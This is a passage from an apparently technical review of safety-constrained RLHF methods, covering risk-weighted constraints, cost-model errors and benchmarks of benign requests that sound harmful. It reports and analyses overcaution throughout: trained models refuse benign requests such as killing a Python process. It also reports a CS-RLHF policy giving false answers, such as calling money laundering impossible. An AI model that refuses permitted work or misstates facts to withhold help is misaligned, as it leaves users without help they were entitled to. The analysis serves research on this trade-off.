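$$\rho_w(\text{ref}) - \rho_w(\pi) = G_w - L_w, \qquad \rho_w = \int_0^1 w(q)\,Q(q)\,dq$$

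$\rho_w$ is called a spectral risk measure when the weights never decrease as $q$ rises. Equal weights give the ordinary average. A weight of 10 on the worst tenth and zero elsewhere gives CVaR. Other versions raise the weight gradually, for example in proportion to $q$ or $q^2$.

#### Why the constraint does not ensure dominance

When every quantile has positive weight, the new policy dominates the reference only if $L_w$ is zero, but RAD's constraint doesn't limit $L_w$. Suppose the reference policy's responses all have a harm cost of 0, while nine tenths of the new policy's responses have a harm cost of −12 and the rest have a harm cost of 30. With equal weights, the gain is 10.8 and the loss is 3. The new policy satisfies $G_w \ge 10$, although a tenth of its responses are much worse than the reference policy's.

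With equal weights, the constraint is looser than a limit on average cost. The new policy's average is −7.8, so it would fail the limit of −10 that Chittepu and colleagues gave Safe RLHF for comparison. Any policy whose average is at least $\kappa$ below the reference policy's has a gain of at least $\kappa$, but the reverse isn't true.

CVaR weights would reject this policy because its worst tenth has no gain. But within the worst tenth, lower costs on some responses can still offset higher costs on others. Suppose those responses all have a harm cost of 20 under the reference policy, and under the new one nine in ten of them have a cost of 5 and the last has a cost of 100. The weighted gain is 13.5, enough to pass, even though CVaR falls by only 5.5 and one response in a hundred now has five times its previous cost.

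Chittepu and colleagues say that their method is guaranteed to reduce $\kappa$ only if these reverse violations vanish, which they say typically happens as training converges. Their comparisons report $G_w - L_w$ but not $L_w$ alone, so they don't show whether the violations vanished. A developer could avoid this condition by limiting $\rho_w$ directly, or require dominance by limiting $L_w$ to zero.

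The training signal has a related weakness. RAD estimates the quantiles from sampled responses and gives each response a bonus for every quantile that its cost does not exceed. With CVaR weights, only quantiles in the worst tenth carry a bonus. Below that range, a response with a cost of −20 gets the same bonus as one with a cost of −2, so extreme safety adds nothing. But $G_w$ also stays the same when a quantile already above the reference rises further, so apart from the effects of a smoothing step that makes the objective easier to differentiate, training does not directly reward lowering the quantiles that break dominance.

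#### Results

Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on BeaverTails prompts with seven sets of weights and three random seeds for each set. The cost model used in training scored 93% of Safe RLHF's responses as safe. The researchers also tested the models on HarmBench, whose prompts were not used in training, by having GPT-4o mini choose the less harmful of two responses.

| Weights in RAD | Scored safe by the cost model | HarmBench: wins against Safe RLHF | Ties | Losses |
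|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 92% | 38.0% | 22.2% | 39.8% |
| Rising with $q$ | 94% | 34.2% | 37.0% | 28.9% |
| Rising with $q^2$ | 96% | 30.4% | 48.9% | 20.7% |
| Exponential | 96% | 28.0% | 52.2% | 19.9% |
| Wang (from insurance pricing) | 96% | 24.7% | 49.7% | 25.5% |
| CVaR, worst tenth | 97% | 28.6% | 46.5% | 24.9% |
| Single quantile, near the 90th percentile | 88% | 39.6% | 28.6% | 31.8% |

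The paper describes RAD as consistently safer than Safe RLHF, but the equal-weight and single-quantile versions had lower shares of safe responses. The single-quantile result also varied widely across seeds, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The CVaR version was the most reliable. As expected from its weights, it had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF but a lower cost in the worst tenth.

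This caution made some versions less helpful. The reward model scored Safe RLHF's responses higher than those of the CVaR, single-quantile and linearly weighted versions more often than not. The other four versions were about as helpful as Safe RLHF by the same measure.

### Harms missing from the estimated tail

When these methods rely on a learned cost, they find the worst responses only among those that the cost model scores as harmful. A severe harm with a low score stays out of the estimated tail, however heavily the method weights that tail. In the running example, a policy could refuse a third of the time and give the disguised answer otherwise. Its estimated costs are −3 and −1, so it meets a limit of zero on the cost of every response, on the share of violations and on CVaR at any level. It also dominates the reference policy, which gives all three responses equally often. Yet two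 thirds of its answers are harmful, the same share as before training.

Overestimating harm costs can also fill the tail with harmless responses. If 2% of responses are harmless but receive higher estimated costs than all the others, the 1% with the highest estimates are all false alarms. Training on them would teach the model to refuse benign requests without preventing any harm.

A cost model trained only on comparisons, such as RAD's, has an unknown zero point, which also matters more here. The zero point cancels when comparing two policies' average costs, but if it varies between prompts, it can change which prompts the worst tenth comes from. With a cost model trained on safe and unsafe labels, the tail may contain the most obvious harms instead of the most severe ones.

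Some of the earlier methods could make the estimated tail more accurate. Taking the maximum score from several cost models would place a harmful response in the tail if any one of them gave it a high score. The calibration method of Chen and colleagues can use human ratings to limit CVaR.

RAD's HarmBench results seem to count against this pessimism, because versions that emphasized the tail did better than Safe RLHF on unfamiliar prompts. The version weighted by $q^2$ showed this most clearly, winning 30.4% of comparisons and losing 20.7%, with standard deviations below 3 points. For the CVaR version, the gap between wins and losses was smaller than the variation between seeds.

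One possible explanation is that emphasizing the tail teaches the model to refuse more broadly, including unfamiliar requests that resemble the worst harms recognized in training. That would be a benefit, but it wouldn't show that the method handles underestimated harms. The cost model might still have scored harmful answers to HarmBench prompts correctly, even though the prompts were new to the policy.

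The gain may also have come partly from refusing too much. GPT-4o mini judged only harmlessness, so a refusal could win even when a more helpful safe answer was possible. This explanation is more plausible for the three versions that lost helpfulness than for the one weighted by $q^2$. The researchers did not measure refusals of benign requests.

The optimizer is a third possibility, since RAD used REINFORCE and Safe RLHF used PPO. The equal-weight version also used REINFORCE and roughly tied with Safe RLHF on HarmBench, which suggests that the weights mattered more. However, the equal-weight version's results varied widely between seeds, and its constraint was looser than Safe RLHF's.

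The single-quantile version had the lowest share of safe responses according to the cost model, but it won more often than it lost on HarmBench. The cost model's scores on familiar prompts therefore poorly predicted the judge's verdicts on new ones. In a more direct test, people would label both models' HarmBench responses, and the cost model would score the same responses. If RAD produced fewer responses that people found harmful but the cost model passed, its advantage would extend to harms that its constraint cannot detect.

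## Unsafe compliance prevented and benign requests refused

RAD's HarmBench results may come partly from refusing too much, and the same doubt applies to every method that raises a harm estimate to allow for uncertainty. A method's value depends on how many benign requests the model refuses for each harmful answer it avoids.

### Why pessimism leads to refusals

Refusals resemble one another, and annotators label nearly all of them safe. Cost models therefore have plenty of consistent data about refusals, so separately trained models should agree that a new one has a low cost. Helpful answers to alarming-sounding requests are rarer and more varied, and annotators are more likely to disagree about them. These answers also share vocabulary with harmful ones, which can raise their estimated cost. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* describes similar false alarms triggered by keywords.

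To see how this affects training, suppose that a policy can either refuse a benign request or answer it, and that the reference policy does each half the time. Let the subscript $f$ stand for the refusal and $a$ for the answer, with rewards $r$, mean estimated costs $\bar c$ and ensemble standard deviations $s$. Under the ensemble rule $\bar c + ks$, the best policy satisfies

$$\ln\frac{\pi(\text{refuse})}{\pi(\text{answer})} = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big[\lambda(\bar c_a - \bar c_f) + \lambda k(s_a - s_f) - (r_a - r_f)\Big]$$

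A safety margin raises the multiplier $\lambda$, which makes refusing more likely whenever answering has a higher estimated cost than refusing. An ensemble penalty makes refusing more likely whenever the cost models disagree more about the answer than about the refusal. Neither effect depends on whether the answer is actually harmful. The same multiplier usually applies to every prompt, so harmful requests that raise it also increase refusals of benign ones.

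Refusals can also spread through the policy's weights, even if the cost model scores every response correctly. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* studies this in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example responses. When a training step teaches the model to give response $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability of giving $y$ to another prompt $x'$ changes roughly in proportion to a similarity $K(x',x)$, which measures how much the model's outputs for the two prompts depend on the same weights.

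The researchers measured this similarity for 25 toxic prompts and 25 benign lookalikes. It stayed high throughout training, so teaching the model to refuse the toxic prompts also made it more likely to refuse the lookalikes. Early in training, the probability of refusing even ordinary requests, such as one to describe how a hurricane forms, rose to about 10%. These experiments did not use reinforcement learning, but it also changes weights that all prompts share, so it seems likely to cause similar spillover.

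### A benign request in the running example

This section adds to the running example a benign request that only sounds dangerous, such as one about killing a Python process, alongside the request for dangerous instructions. A refusal has a reward of 0 and a cost of −3, as before. The helpful answer has a reward of 3, but the cost model rates it less safe than the refusal, with a cost of −0.5. The reference policy gives each response half the time, and $\beta = 1$.

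With $\lambda = 1$ and no pessimism, the trained policy refuses the benign request 38% of the time. The table shows the effects of two separate changes. The first adds a safety margin that raises the multiplier to 2. The second keeps $\lambda = 1$ but replaces the single cost model with five and trains on their mean plus two standard deviations ($k = 2$). As before, the ensemble's standard deviation is 2.5 for the disguised harmful answer and zero for refusals.

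| Method | Harmful answers to the harmful request | Refusals of the benign request |
|---|---|---|
| No pessimism | 73% | 38% |
| Safety margin ($\lambda = 2$) | 27% | 88% |
| Ensemble, standard deviation of 0.25 on the benign answer | 3.5% | 50% |
| Ensemble, standard deviation of 1.5 on the benign answer | 3.5% | 92% |

The margin does badly because it relies on the same cost scores that caused the problem. The cost model gives the benign answer a higher cost (−0.5) than the disguised harmful one (−1). Raising the multiplier by 1 therefore lowers the log-odds of answering the benign request by 2.5, but lowers the log-odds of giving the disguised answer by only 2.

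The ensemble penalty lowers the log-odds of the disguised answer by 5, and of the benign answer by 0.5 if the models nearly agree about it or by 3 if they don't. The ensemble's advantage depends on the models disagreeing less about benign answers than about disguised harm. If all five models shared the blind spot, harmful answers would stay at 73% while benign refusals would still rise to 50% or 92%, so pessimism would make the policy less useful without making it safer.

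### How bad a harmful answer must be

Whether a method is worth using also depends on how common harmful requests are. Let $h$ be the share of requests that are harmful. If a method lowers the rate of harmful answers to them by $\Delta_H$ and raises the rate of benign refusals by $\Delta_F$, it breaks even when one harmful answer is as bad as

$$\frac{1-h}{h}\cdot\frac{\Delta_F}{\Delta_H}$$

benign refusals. If 1% of requests are harmful, the first factor is 99. The margin in the example lowers harmful answers by 46 percentage points and raises benign refusals by 50, so a harmful answer must be as bad as about 108 benign refusals to justify it. The figure is about 17 for the better ensemble and 78 for the worse one.

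These figures assume that every benign request sounds alarming, but most don't. Suppose instead that 1% of requests are harmful, 5% are benign lookalikes and the other 94% are so plainly harmless that pessimism doesn't affect them. The first factor falls from 99 to 5, and the break-even values fall to about 5 for the margin and 1 for the better ensemble. A developer who measures over-refusal only on lookalikes also needs to know how often users send them.

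The severity of the harm matters just as much. A hundred needless refusals may be acceptable if they prevent instructions that could kill people, but excessive if they only prevent a tasteless joke. Repeated requests also raise the risk. If someone asks for dangerous instructions five times and each response is an independent draw, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 79% at the margin's 27% rate and 16% at the ensemble's 3.5% rate.

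### Comparing methods fairly

A single pair of rates often can't rank two methods. In the example, the worse ensemble gives fewer harmful answers than the margin but refuses slightly more benign requests. Each method has a setting that trades one rate for the other, such as the size of the margin or the value of $k$. A fair comparison varies that setting to trace a curve for each method, then compares benign refusal rates at points where the methods have the same rate of harmful answers.

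The next table does this for the example. It also includes a crude baseline, which takes the policy trained without pessimism and refuses a random share of all requests.

| Method | Benign refusals when 27% of answers to the harmful request are harmful | Benign refusals when 3.5% are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Safety margin | 88% | 99% |
| Random refusal | 77% | 97% |
| Ensemble, standard deviation of 0.25 on the benign answer | 43% | 50% |
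| Ensemble, standard deviation of 1.5 on the benign answer | 67% | 92% |
| Ensemble, standard deviation of 2.5 on the benign answer | 83% | 99% |

The margin does worse than random refusal because the cost model ranks the benign answer as more harmful than the disguised harmful one. The ensemble also does worse than random refusal when its members disagree as much about the benign answer as about the disguised harmful one. Random refusal is a useful minimum standard because it is easy to simulate from published rates. Overman and Bayati similarly compared their method with random deferral.

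In *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) traced such curves for Llama-2-7B by setting the weight on a safety loss to five values between 0.1 and 0.9. The trade-off was worse when the safety data and the task data contained similar kinds of prompts. However, the "safety" data were general instructions with no particular focus on harm, and the researchers measured training losses instead of refusals.

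Their theory bounds the loss in capability by a sum over prompts that appear in both datasets. Taken literally, this implies that refusing one request never conflicts with answering another that is worded differently. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* found similarity between toxic prompts and benign lookalikes, which suggests that the theory is too optimistic for real networks.

The other main requirement is a suitable judge. The training cost model can't independently check for harm, and it can't decide which requests are benign either, because its false alarms would make over-refusal look justified. Over-refusal needs its own judge, because a refusal and a good answer can both be harmless. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) uses GPT-5.1 as this judge. It tells GPT-5.1 that the user's instruction is benign despite sounding harmful, and has it judge only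 whether the model refused without good reason.

### Benchmarks of benign requests

Prompts in over-refusal tests range from obviously harmless to borderline. *OR-Bench* (2024) gives as examples a question about Harry Potter's criminal history and a shopkeeper's question about common shoplifting methods. The Harry Potter question comes from XSTest, an older benchmark with handwritten prompts.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* tested models on XSTest, OR-Bench and three other sets. The last column below gives results for Qwen2.5-7B after ordinary safety fine-tuning on 20,000 general examples and 1,000 toxic prompts with safe refusals.

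| Benchmark | Benign prompts | Source of the prompts | Refused by Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | Handwritten, with expert checks | 34% |
| CoCoNot | 379 | Handwritten seeds plus GPT-4 variations, with checks by models and people | 13% |
| OR-Bench | 1,319 | Mixtral 8x7B, with checks by several models | 66% |
| OKTest | 300 | GPT-4, with human review and light editing | 13% |
| PHTest | 3,269 | An automated generation tool, with checks by GPT-4 | 20% |

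The same model refuses 13% of the prompts on one benchmark and 66% on another, so an over-refusal rate means little without the name of the benchmark. Rates from different papers are also hard to compare, even on the same benchmark. On OR-Bench, Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3-8B refused 11% of benign requests, while *Discern Truth from Falsehood* reported 41% for its version of the model. The two studies tuned the model differently and detected refusals in different ways.

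Automatic generation makes large test sets easier to build but also makes errors in them more likely. If a generator writes a request that is actually dangerous and the checking models fail to flag it, the benchmark will count a correct refusal as a mistake. A method that scores better because it answers such prompts may be less safe.

Two newer benchmarks are FalseReject, which has about 1,100 test prompts, and FORTRESS, which covers national security and public safety. FORTRESS is useful for studying rare, severe harms because its benign prompts include legitimate questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics, where models tend to refuse most often.

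FalseReject sorts responses into direct refusals, safe partial answers and full answers. In one experiment in *OPIUM* (2026), a model fully answered 61% of the benign prompts and gave at least a safe partial answer to 94%. Its over-refusal rate is therefore 39% if partial answers count as refusals and 6% if they don't.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook that shares its title with the statistical review, gives a well-known example of an early model that refused to explain how to kill a Linux process because harming "any other living being" is wrong. The textbook reports that such behaviour has become less prominent, argues that blaming the training method is inaccurate, and recommends changing the training data. This means that over-refusal isn't inevitable in constrained RLHF, but a cost model that scores helpful answers as risky will still push the policy towards it.

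### Experiments that measure both sides

Several recent experiments test whether training can reduce either unsafe compliance or refusals of benign requests without increasing the other. None uses a pessimistic harm cost, but they show how much an operating point can be improved.

#### Separating harmful requests from lookalikes

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* adds a training stage before ordinary safety tuning. This stage uses 250 benign prompts from XSTest that resemble toxic ones, along with 500 toxic prompts, to train the model's earlier layers to represent the two groups differently while the later layers stay frozen. It is meant to reduce the similarity between the groups that leads a model trained to refuse toxic prompts to refuse benign ones too.

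The table compares this method with ordinary safety tuning and with SCANS, which uses a separate classifier to decide when to strengthen or weaken refusals as the model runs. In each cell, the first figure is the share of 938 toxic prompts that received an unsafe response, as judged by a version of Llama Guard. The second is the share of OR-Bench prompts that the model refused.

| Model | Ordinary safety tuning | SCANS | Separation before safety tuning |
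|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28% / 28% | 35% / 13% | 19% / 17% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5% / 66% | 6% / 50% | 6% / 29% |
| Llama-3-8B | 7% / 41% | 12% / 14% | 9% / 15% |

The extra stage reduced both unsafe responses and refusals for the smallest model. For Qwen2.5-7B, it more than halved refusals, while unsafe responses rose by one point. On the smallest model, SCANS led to fewer refusals than separation but almost twice as many unsafe responses.

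Simply adding the XSTest lookalikes to the safety-tuning data, with helpful answers, cut Qwen2.5-7B's OR-Bench refusals to 47%, compared with 29% for separation. However, separation slightly lowered most scores on general knowledge and reasoning tests, and GPT-4o mini preferred the ordinary model's answers somewhat more often for the two larger models. The study detected refusals by searching for set phrases, which can miss an evasive answer that contains none of them.

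An ensemble of cost models needs the same separation between benign and harmful answers. If every network represents the two similarly, the models may be equally uncertain about both, and the penalty will then do no better than random refusal in the example.

#### Steering a finished model

*OPIUM* changes a model's activations as it generates text, without changing its weights. It starts from a refusal vector, a direction in the activations that makes refusals more likely. Adding this vector to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lowered the rate of harmful compliance on 320 HarmBench prompts from 32.5% to 14.1%, and the rate of full answers to 318 benign FalseReject prompts from 56.3% to 38.4%.

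The vector thus reduced harmful compliance by 18 percentage points and full answers to benign requests by 18 points, about the same ratio as the margin in the running example. It still did better than random refusal, which would have left only 24% of benign requests fully answered at 14.1% harmful compliance.

OPIUM optimizes the vector for both low harmful compliance and full answers to benign requests. On the same model, harmful compliance was 27.5% and full answers to benign requests rose to 61.3%. Both rates were better than the original model's, but most of the refusal vector's safety gain was lost. These two points don't show whether OPIUM would still have the advantage for a developer who needs harmful compliance below 15%, so a full curve of the two rates is more useful.

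On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, OPIUM gave full answers to 41.0% of prompts, compared with 39.0% for the ordinary refusal vector. The difference is about six prompts, too few to establish an improvement.

#### Rewarding harmful reasoning and safe answers

In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model that reasons before it answers. They argue that many safety-trained models decide to refuse too early and use their reasoning only to confirm that decision. To counter this, they rewarded the model for exploring harmful ideas in its reasoning and then giving a safe answer, and for being helpful on harmless prompts.

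Applying the sum of the two safety rewards to the whole response did not work. The model quickly learned to give safe answers, but its reasoning then kept growing more harmful, even on harmless prompts, and its answers to those prompts became less helpful. Kim and Kumar fixed this by applying one reward only to the reasoning and the other only to the answer.

The evaluation measured how often the model resisted two kinds of automated attack on HarmBench prompts, and how often it complied with benign prompts from XSTest, FORTRESS and FalseReject. The model's combined score was 0.930, compared with 0.892 for a model that received a safety reward only for its final answer. A larger seven-billion-parameter model from earlier work scored 0.909.

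The combined score is the quadratic mean, $\sqrt{(a^2+b^2)/2}$, of the share of attacks withstood ($a$) and the share of benign requests answered ($b$), which favours models with unequal rates. A model that withstands 90% of attacks and answers 90% of benign requests scores 0.90, and so does one that withstands every attack but answers only 79% of benign requests. A model that refuses everything still scores 0.71. We therefore can't tell from the gain from 0.892 to 0.930 how many benign refusals the method prevented, although Kim and Kumar report that their model over-refused least of those they compared.

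#### A separate limit for every prompt

*Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) gives each training example its own multiplier instead of a shared one, so a difficult harmful prompt doesn't increase the pressure to refuse other prompts. The method uses supervised fine-tuning without a cost model and keeps the model close to a helpful but unsafe reference model on benign instructions. It also requires the probability of a standard refusal to be above one threshold for each unsafe prompt and below another for each safe prompt.

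Separate multipliers alone would not solve the running example. With a limit of zero on each prompt's estimated average cost, the benign request meets its limit without a penalty, so the policy refuses it only 5% of the time, but harmful answers stay at 94%. Tightening both limits to −2.14 cuts harmful answers to 43%. It also raises benign refusals to 66%, only slightly below the 75% under a shared multiplier, because the cost model still overrates the danger of the benign answer. Hounie and colleagues avoid this problem because they start with prompts labeled safe or unsafe and set opposite requirements for the two groups.

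A seven-billion-parameter Llama model trained on about 12,000 unsafe prompts from BeaverTails refused 100% of held-out unsafe prompts, and its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction-following, fell by 5%. Reaching the same refusal rate with limits on averages instead of individual limits, or with the other methods tested, lowered the win rate by 9%. Relaxing the individual limits, with a penalty that grew with the square of each violation, recovered some performance but led to fewer refusals of unsafe prompts.

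These results are weaker evidence about over-refusal than they seem. The safe prompts in training were ordinary Alpaca instructions, and AlpacaEval also measures the quality of answers to benign instructions, not how often a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous. A model's score could drop very little on such a test even if it refused many of those requests. The refusal count can also be wrong, because it includes any response that opens with one of four phrases, such as "I'm sorry". It would count the disguised harmful answer in the running example as a refusal if that answer began with an apology.

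### The missing tests of HC-RLHF and RAD

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* and the RAD paper by Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that stronger safety training can cause needless refusals, but neither tests benign requests that resemble harmful ones.

Both papers measure helpfulness mainly by win rate, which is how often the reward model scores one model's response higher than another's. Win rate doesn't show how often a model refuses benign requests. If one model refuses 30% of benign requests and the other refuses none, the first can still look more helpful. It wins 56% of all comparisons if its answers to the other 70% win four times in five, even if all its refusals lose. If both models refuse everything, the reward model will still score one refusal higher than the other, and the more polite model may have the higher win rate.

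Refusing a harmful request may be the best response, so a low reward there may not be a mistake. Sorting the results by safety label, as both papers do, doesn't identify needless refusals, because the cost model counts them as safe. HC-RLHF's win rates from GPT-4o mini don't measure over-refusal either.

Testing either method directly would require only about 1,600 responses per model: 250 for the benign prompts in XSTest and 1,319 for OR-Bench.

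## Correcting the cost model instead of allowing for its errors

Pessimism makes a policy refuse benign requests whenever the cost model is unsure about the answers. A developer can instead try to make the cost model more accurate, which can reduce both harmful answers and refusals of benign requests. In the running example, the better ensemble cut harmful answers from 73% to 3.5% but raised refusals of benign requests from 38% to 50%. Suppose the developer corrects the single cost model so that it scores the disguised harmful answer at 4 and the benign answer at −3, the same as a refusal. At the same multiplier, the policy still gives harmful answers 3.5% of the time but refuses only 5% of benign requests. The hard part is getting the better or additional labels needed for the correction.

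### False alarms from alarming words

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* argues that Safe RLHF's cost model reacts to alarming words more than to meaning. The paper proposes a replacement, CS-RLHF, and scores the same responses with both cost models, counting any score above 0.5 as unsafe.

| Request | Response | Safe RLHF score | CS-RLHF score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good ways of killing time at the airport | Suggests reading, games and people watching | 0.586 | 0.018 |
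| How investigators detect poison | Describes laboratory tests | 0.598 | 0.02 |
| A good place to commit a murder | Declines and suggests talking to someone | 0.985 | 0.076 |

The last row is the most worrying for training, because a constraint on those scores would push the policy away from a plain refusal.

The paper also claims that harmful responses can pass unnoticed if they avoid such words, which would mean the cost model underestimates harm, but most of the evidence concerns false alarms. In one test, the researchers trained their own cost model on Safe RLHF's data and compared it with Safe RLHF's cost model on 1,000 labelled responses. Safe RLHF's model flagged all 534 unsafe responses, but also 422 of the 466 safe ones. The new model flagged only 22 safe responses but missed eight unsafe ones.

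An expert check gave a similar result. Of 1,000 responses from the Safe RLHF policy, the new cost model classified 786 as safe and the old one classified 94 as safe. Experts judged 72 of the 786 and 8 of the 94 to be unsafe, or about 9% in both cases. The paper describes its cost model as roughly eight times more efficient at identifying unsafe responses, but that ratio compares how many responses each model classified as safe.

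These figures for the old cost model are hard to reconcile with earlier ones. It flagged 422 of 466 safe responses, which implies an overall accuracy of 58%, while Dai and colleagues reported about 86% for a cost model trained on data from all three rounds. In the experiments of Peng and colleagues, the cost model rated 90.6% of the Safe RLHF policy's responses as safe, though the prompts were different. A shifted zero point could explain the gap. If so, recalibrating the old cost model might remove many of its false alarms.

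The paper attributes the cost model's errors to pairwise training, but it undercounts the safety labels in Safe RLHF's published loss. In the paper's worked example, comparisons raise a safe response's cost to about 0.1. Counting the labels as the published loss does gives a cost of −0.45, well inside the safe range.

An earlier experiment by Dai and colleagues also counts against training on safety labels alone. When they used a safety classifier's output as the cost, the policy's harmlessness improved much less than with their combined loss. CS-RLHF's better scores may therefore come as much from its data or starting point as from its loss. Its cost model started from Llama-2-7B-chat, which Meta had already tuned for safety, while Safe RLHF's started from a plain pretrained model.

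### Absolute labels and a fixed penalty

The CS-RLHF researchers trained their cost model by fine-tuning the last six layers of Llama-2-7B-chat on 2,500 prompt-response pairs that people had labelled safe or unsafe. The pairs include jailbreaks and harmless answers that contain sensitive words. The cost is the predicted probability that a response is unsafe, so it lies between 0 and 1.

CS-RLHF also replaces the adaptive multiplier with a fixed weight $\lambda$, set to 20 in the main experiments. With $J_R$ for the average reward, $\bar C$ for the average cost and $\tau$ for the cost limit, training maximizes

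$$J_R - \lambda\,\max(\bar C - \tau,\, 0)$$

plus the usual KL penalty. In theory, this changes little. In the running example with a limit of zero, any fixed weight above 0.23 leads to the same policy as the adaptive multiplier, which gives harmful answers 94% of the time. The penalty switches off once the estimated average meets the limit, even if the estimate is wrong.

The researchers trained one policy for each combination of cost model and training rule. People and the WildGuard classifier then judged the policies' responses to 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, a public set of jailbreak tests.

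| Cost model | Training rule | Safe, judged by people | Safe and helpful, judged by people | Safe, judged by WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adaptive multiplier | 57.0% | 47.0% | 53.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 67.5% | 62.5% | 63.5% |
| CS-RLHF | Adaptive multiplier | 71.0% | 64.5% | 68.0% |
| CS-RLHF | Fixed penalty | 91.5% | 85.5% | 93.5% |

Changing the cost model alone raised safety by 14 points, changing the penalty alone raised it by 10.5, and changing both raised it by 34.5. A test on the paper's own prompts showed the same pattern, with safe responses rising from 64.0% to 93.6%. People and WildGuard agreed, so the policy is unlikely to have merely learned to score well on its own cost model.

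The penalty may have helped because training applies it to each batch separately. A batch that happens to contain several harmful responses incurs a penalty even when the overall average is within the limit, so good batches can't fully offset bad ones. RePO similarly penalizes individual responses.

CS-RLHF's safety gain looks smaller against SACPO, a stronger baseline. On 1,172 prompts, human judges preferred CS-RLHF to Safe RLHF 59% of the time for harmlessness and 54% for helpfulness, counting ties as half. Against SACPO, the figures were 52% and 60%. By the paper's count, CS-RLHF gave 919 safe responses and SACPO gave 922, so SACPO was about as safe without a separate cost model.

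A larger penalty weight brought back the trade-off between safety and usefulness. At $\lambda = 30$, the cost model rated every response safe, but many responses had low rewards, and the researchers concluded that the penalty was suppressing useful answers.

### What the certificate covers

The word "certifiable" refers to a theorem about the best policy for this objective. By the theorem, if every reward lies between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, and $\lambda \ge R_{\max}/\epsilon$, that policy's average learned cost exceeds the limit by at most $\epsilon$. The proof also implicitly assumes that the average reward is not negative. Without that assumption, the minimum $\lambda$ doubles to $2R_{\max}/\epsilon$.

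The experiments use a $\lambda$ that was not chosen this way. If rewards range from −5 to 5, $\lambda = 20$ gives $\epsilon = 0.5$. With a cost limit of 0.5, the theorem permits an average cost of 1, the highest possible.

A limit of 0.5 is weak, since a policy can meet it when half of its responses are certainly harmful and the rest are certainly safe. The paper's settings list thresholds of −0.4 and −0.5, presumably meaning limits of 0.4 and 0.5. If the minus signs are literal, no policy could meet the limits, and the penalty would never switch off.

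A second guarantee covers single responses at generation time. The developer draws several candidates and picks the one with the highest reward minus penalty. If at least one candidate meets the limit and $\lambda$ is large enough, the chosen response exceeds the limit by at most $\epsilon$. With ten candidates for each of 80 prompts, an expert judged 76 of CS-RLHF's chosen responses safe, compared with 49 of Safe RLHF's. Like HC-RLHF's confidence bound, both guarantees apply to the learned cost, so they don't cover harms that the cost model misses.

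### Labels that ignore intent

CS-RLHF labels a response unsafe if it contains information that could help someone do harm, whatever the user's stated or likely purpose. It leaves accounting for intent to future work.

In one example, a user asks how citizens in a dystopian story could smuggle information past surveillance. The response mentions secret codes, hidden messages in art, and the Tor browser. Annotators labelled it unsafe, and the cost model scored it 0.994. A policy trained on that score would learn to avoid ordinary help with fiction. The rule would also count as unsafe an answer to the OR-Bench shopkeeper who asks about common shoplifting methods, a request the benchmark treats as benign.

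The rule can reward false answers as well. When a novelist asks how a character could pick a basic lock, the CS-RLHF policy replies that it can't be done without a lockpick and suggests calling a locksmith. Asked how to launder money through a business, it replies that this is impossible. Both answers withhold harmful detail, but the first doesn't help the novelist write the scene and the second is false.

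The paper's XSTest results offer limited reassurance. The CS-RLHF cost model scored 0.96 on its own policy's responses, compared with 0.32 for Safe RLHF's. The score appears to count how often a cost model accepts a response as safe, so a cost model that accepted everything would score a perfect 1. Human verdicts on the same responses are more useful. Taken at face value, they show that CS-RLHF reduced refusals of benign prompts from 11.6% to 10.0%, a difference of only four prompts, and failures to refuse harmful ones from 10.5% to 4.5%. XSTest also relies heavily on alarming words with harmless meanings, which CS-RLHF's training data covers well, so its results are weak evidence of how CS-RLHF handles requests where the useful details could also help a criminal.

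### Correcting noisy labels with a few clean ones

Relabelling a whole dataset is expensive. *CleanRM*, from October 2026, instead uses a small set of clean labels to correct a large set of noisy ones. It trains a reward model, with no separate harm cost or limit, but the same correction would apply to a cost model's safe and unsafe labels.

To apply it to harm, let a label of 1 mean harmful and 0 mean safe. Let $\mu$ be the chance that annotators mark a harmful response as safe, and $\nu$ the chance that they mark a safe one as harmful. Both vary from response to response. If $\ell_1$ and $\ell_0$ are the ordinary training losses for the two labels, the corrected losses are

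$$\tilde\ell_1 = \frac{(1-\nu)\,\ell_1 - \mu\,\ell_0}{1-\mu-\nu}, \qquad \tilde\ell_0 = \frac{(1-\mu)\,\ell_0 - \nu\,\ell_1}{1-\mu-\nu}$$

Suppose annotators miss a type of harm 20% of the time and never raise false alarms. A "harmful" label then contributes $1.25\,\ell_1 - 0.25\,\ell_0$, and a "safe" label contributes $\ell_0$. For a harmful response, the loss averaged over the 80% of correct labels and the 20% of wrong ones is $\ell_1$, as if every label were right.

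The correction gets less stable as labels get less accurate. If annotators miss the harm 90% of the time, each "harmful" label contributes $10\,\ell_1 - 9\,\ell_0$, so a handful of labels can dominate training. If they always miss it, the correction's denominator is zero, so the correction is undefined.

A second network estimates $\mu$ and $\nu$ for each response. CleanRM uses these estimates to recover a corrected label, then adjusts the network until the corrected examples match the clean ones as closely as possible. It matches them by optimal transport, using both the labels and the similarity of the texts. It therefore compares a noisy label on a chemistry answer mainly with clean labels on similar answers, if the clean set has any.

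The researchers kept 5% of the training labels clean and flipped some of the rest. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the reward model's predictions explained 80.3% of the variance in the clean test labels, compared with 65.2% without correction. Using one error rate for all responses gave 68.9%, which supports estimating the rates separately.

They then trained two policies of about eight billion parameters each on these reward models. The table gives safety scores on HarmBench, FFT (which tests factuality, fairness and toxicity) and DAN (a set of jailbreak prompts). TrainRef was the strongest competing correction method.

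| Policy and benchmark | No correction | TrainRef | CleanRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, HarmBench | 0.665 | 0.749 | 0.794 |
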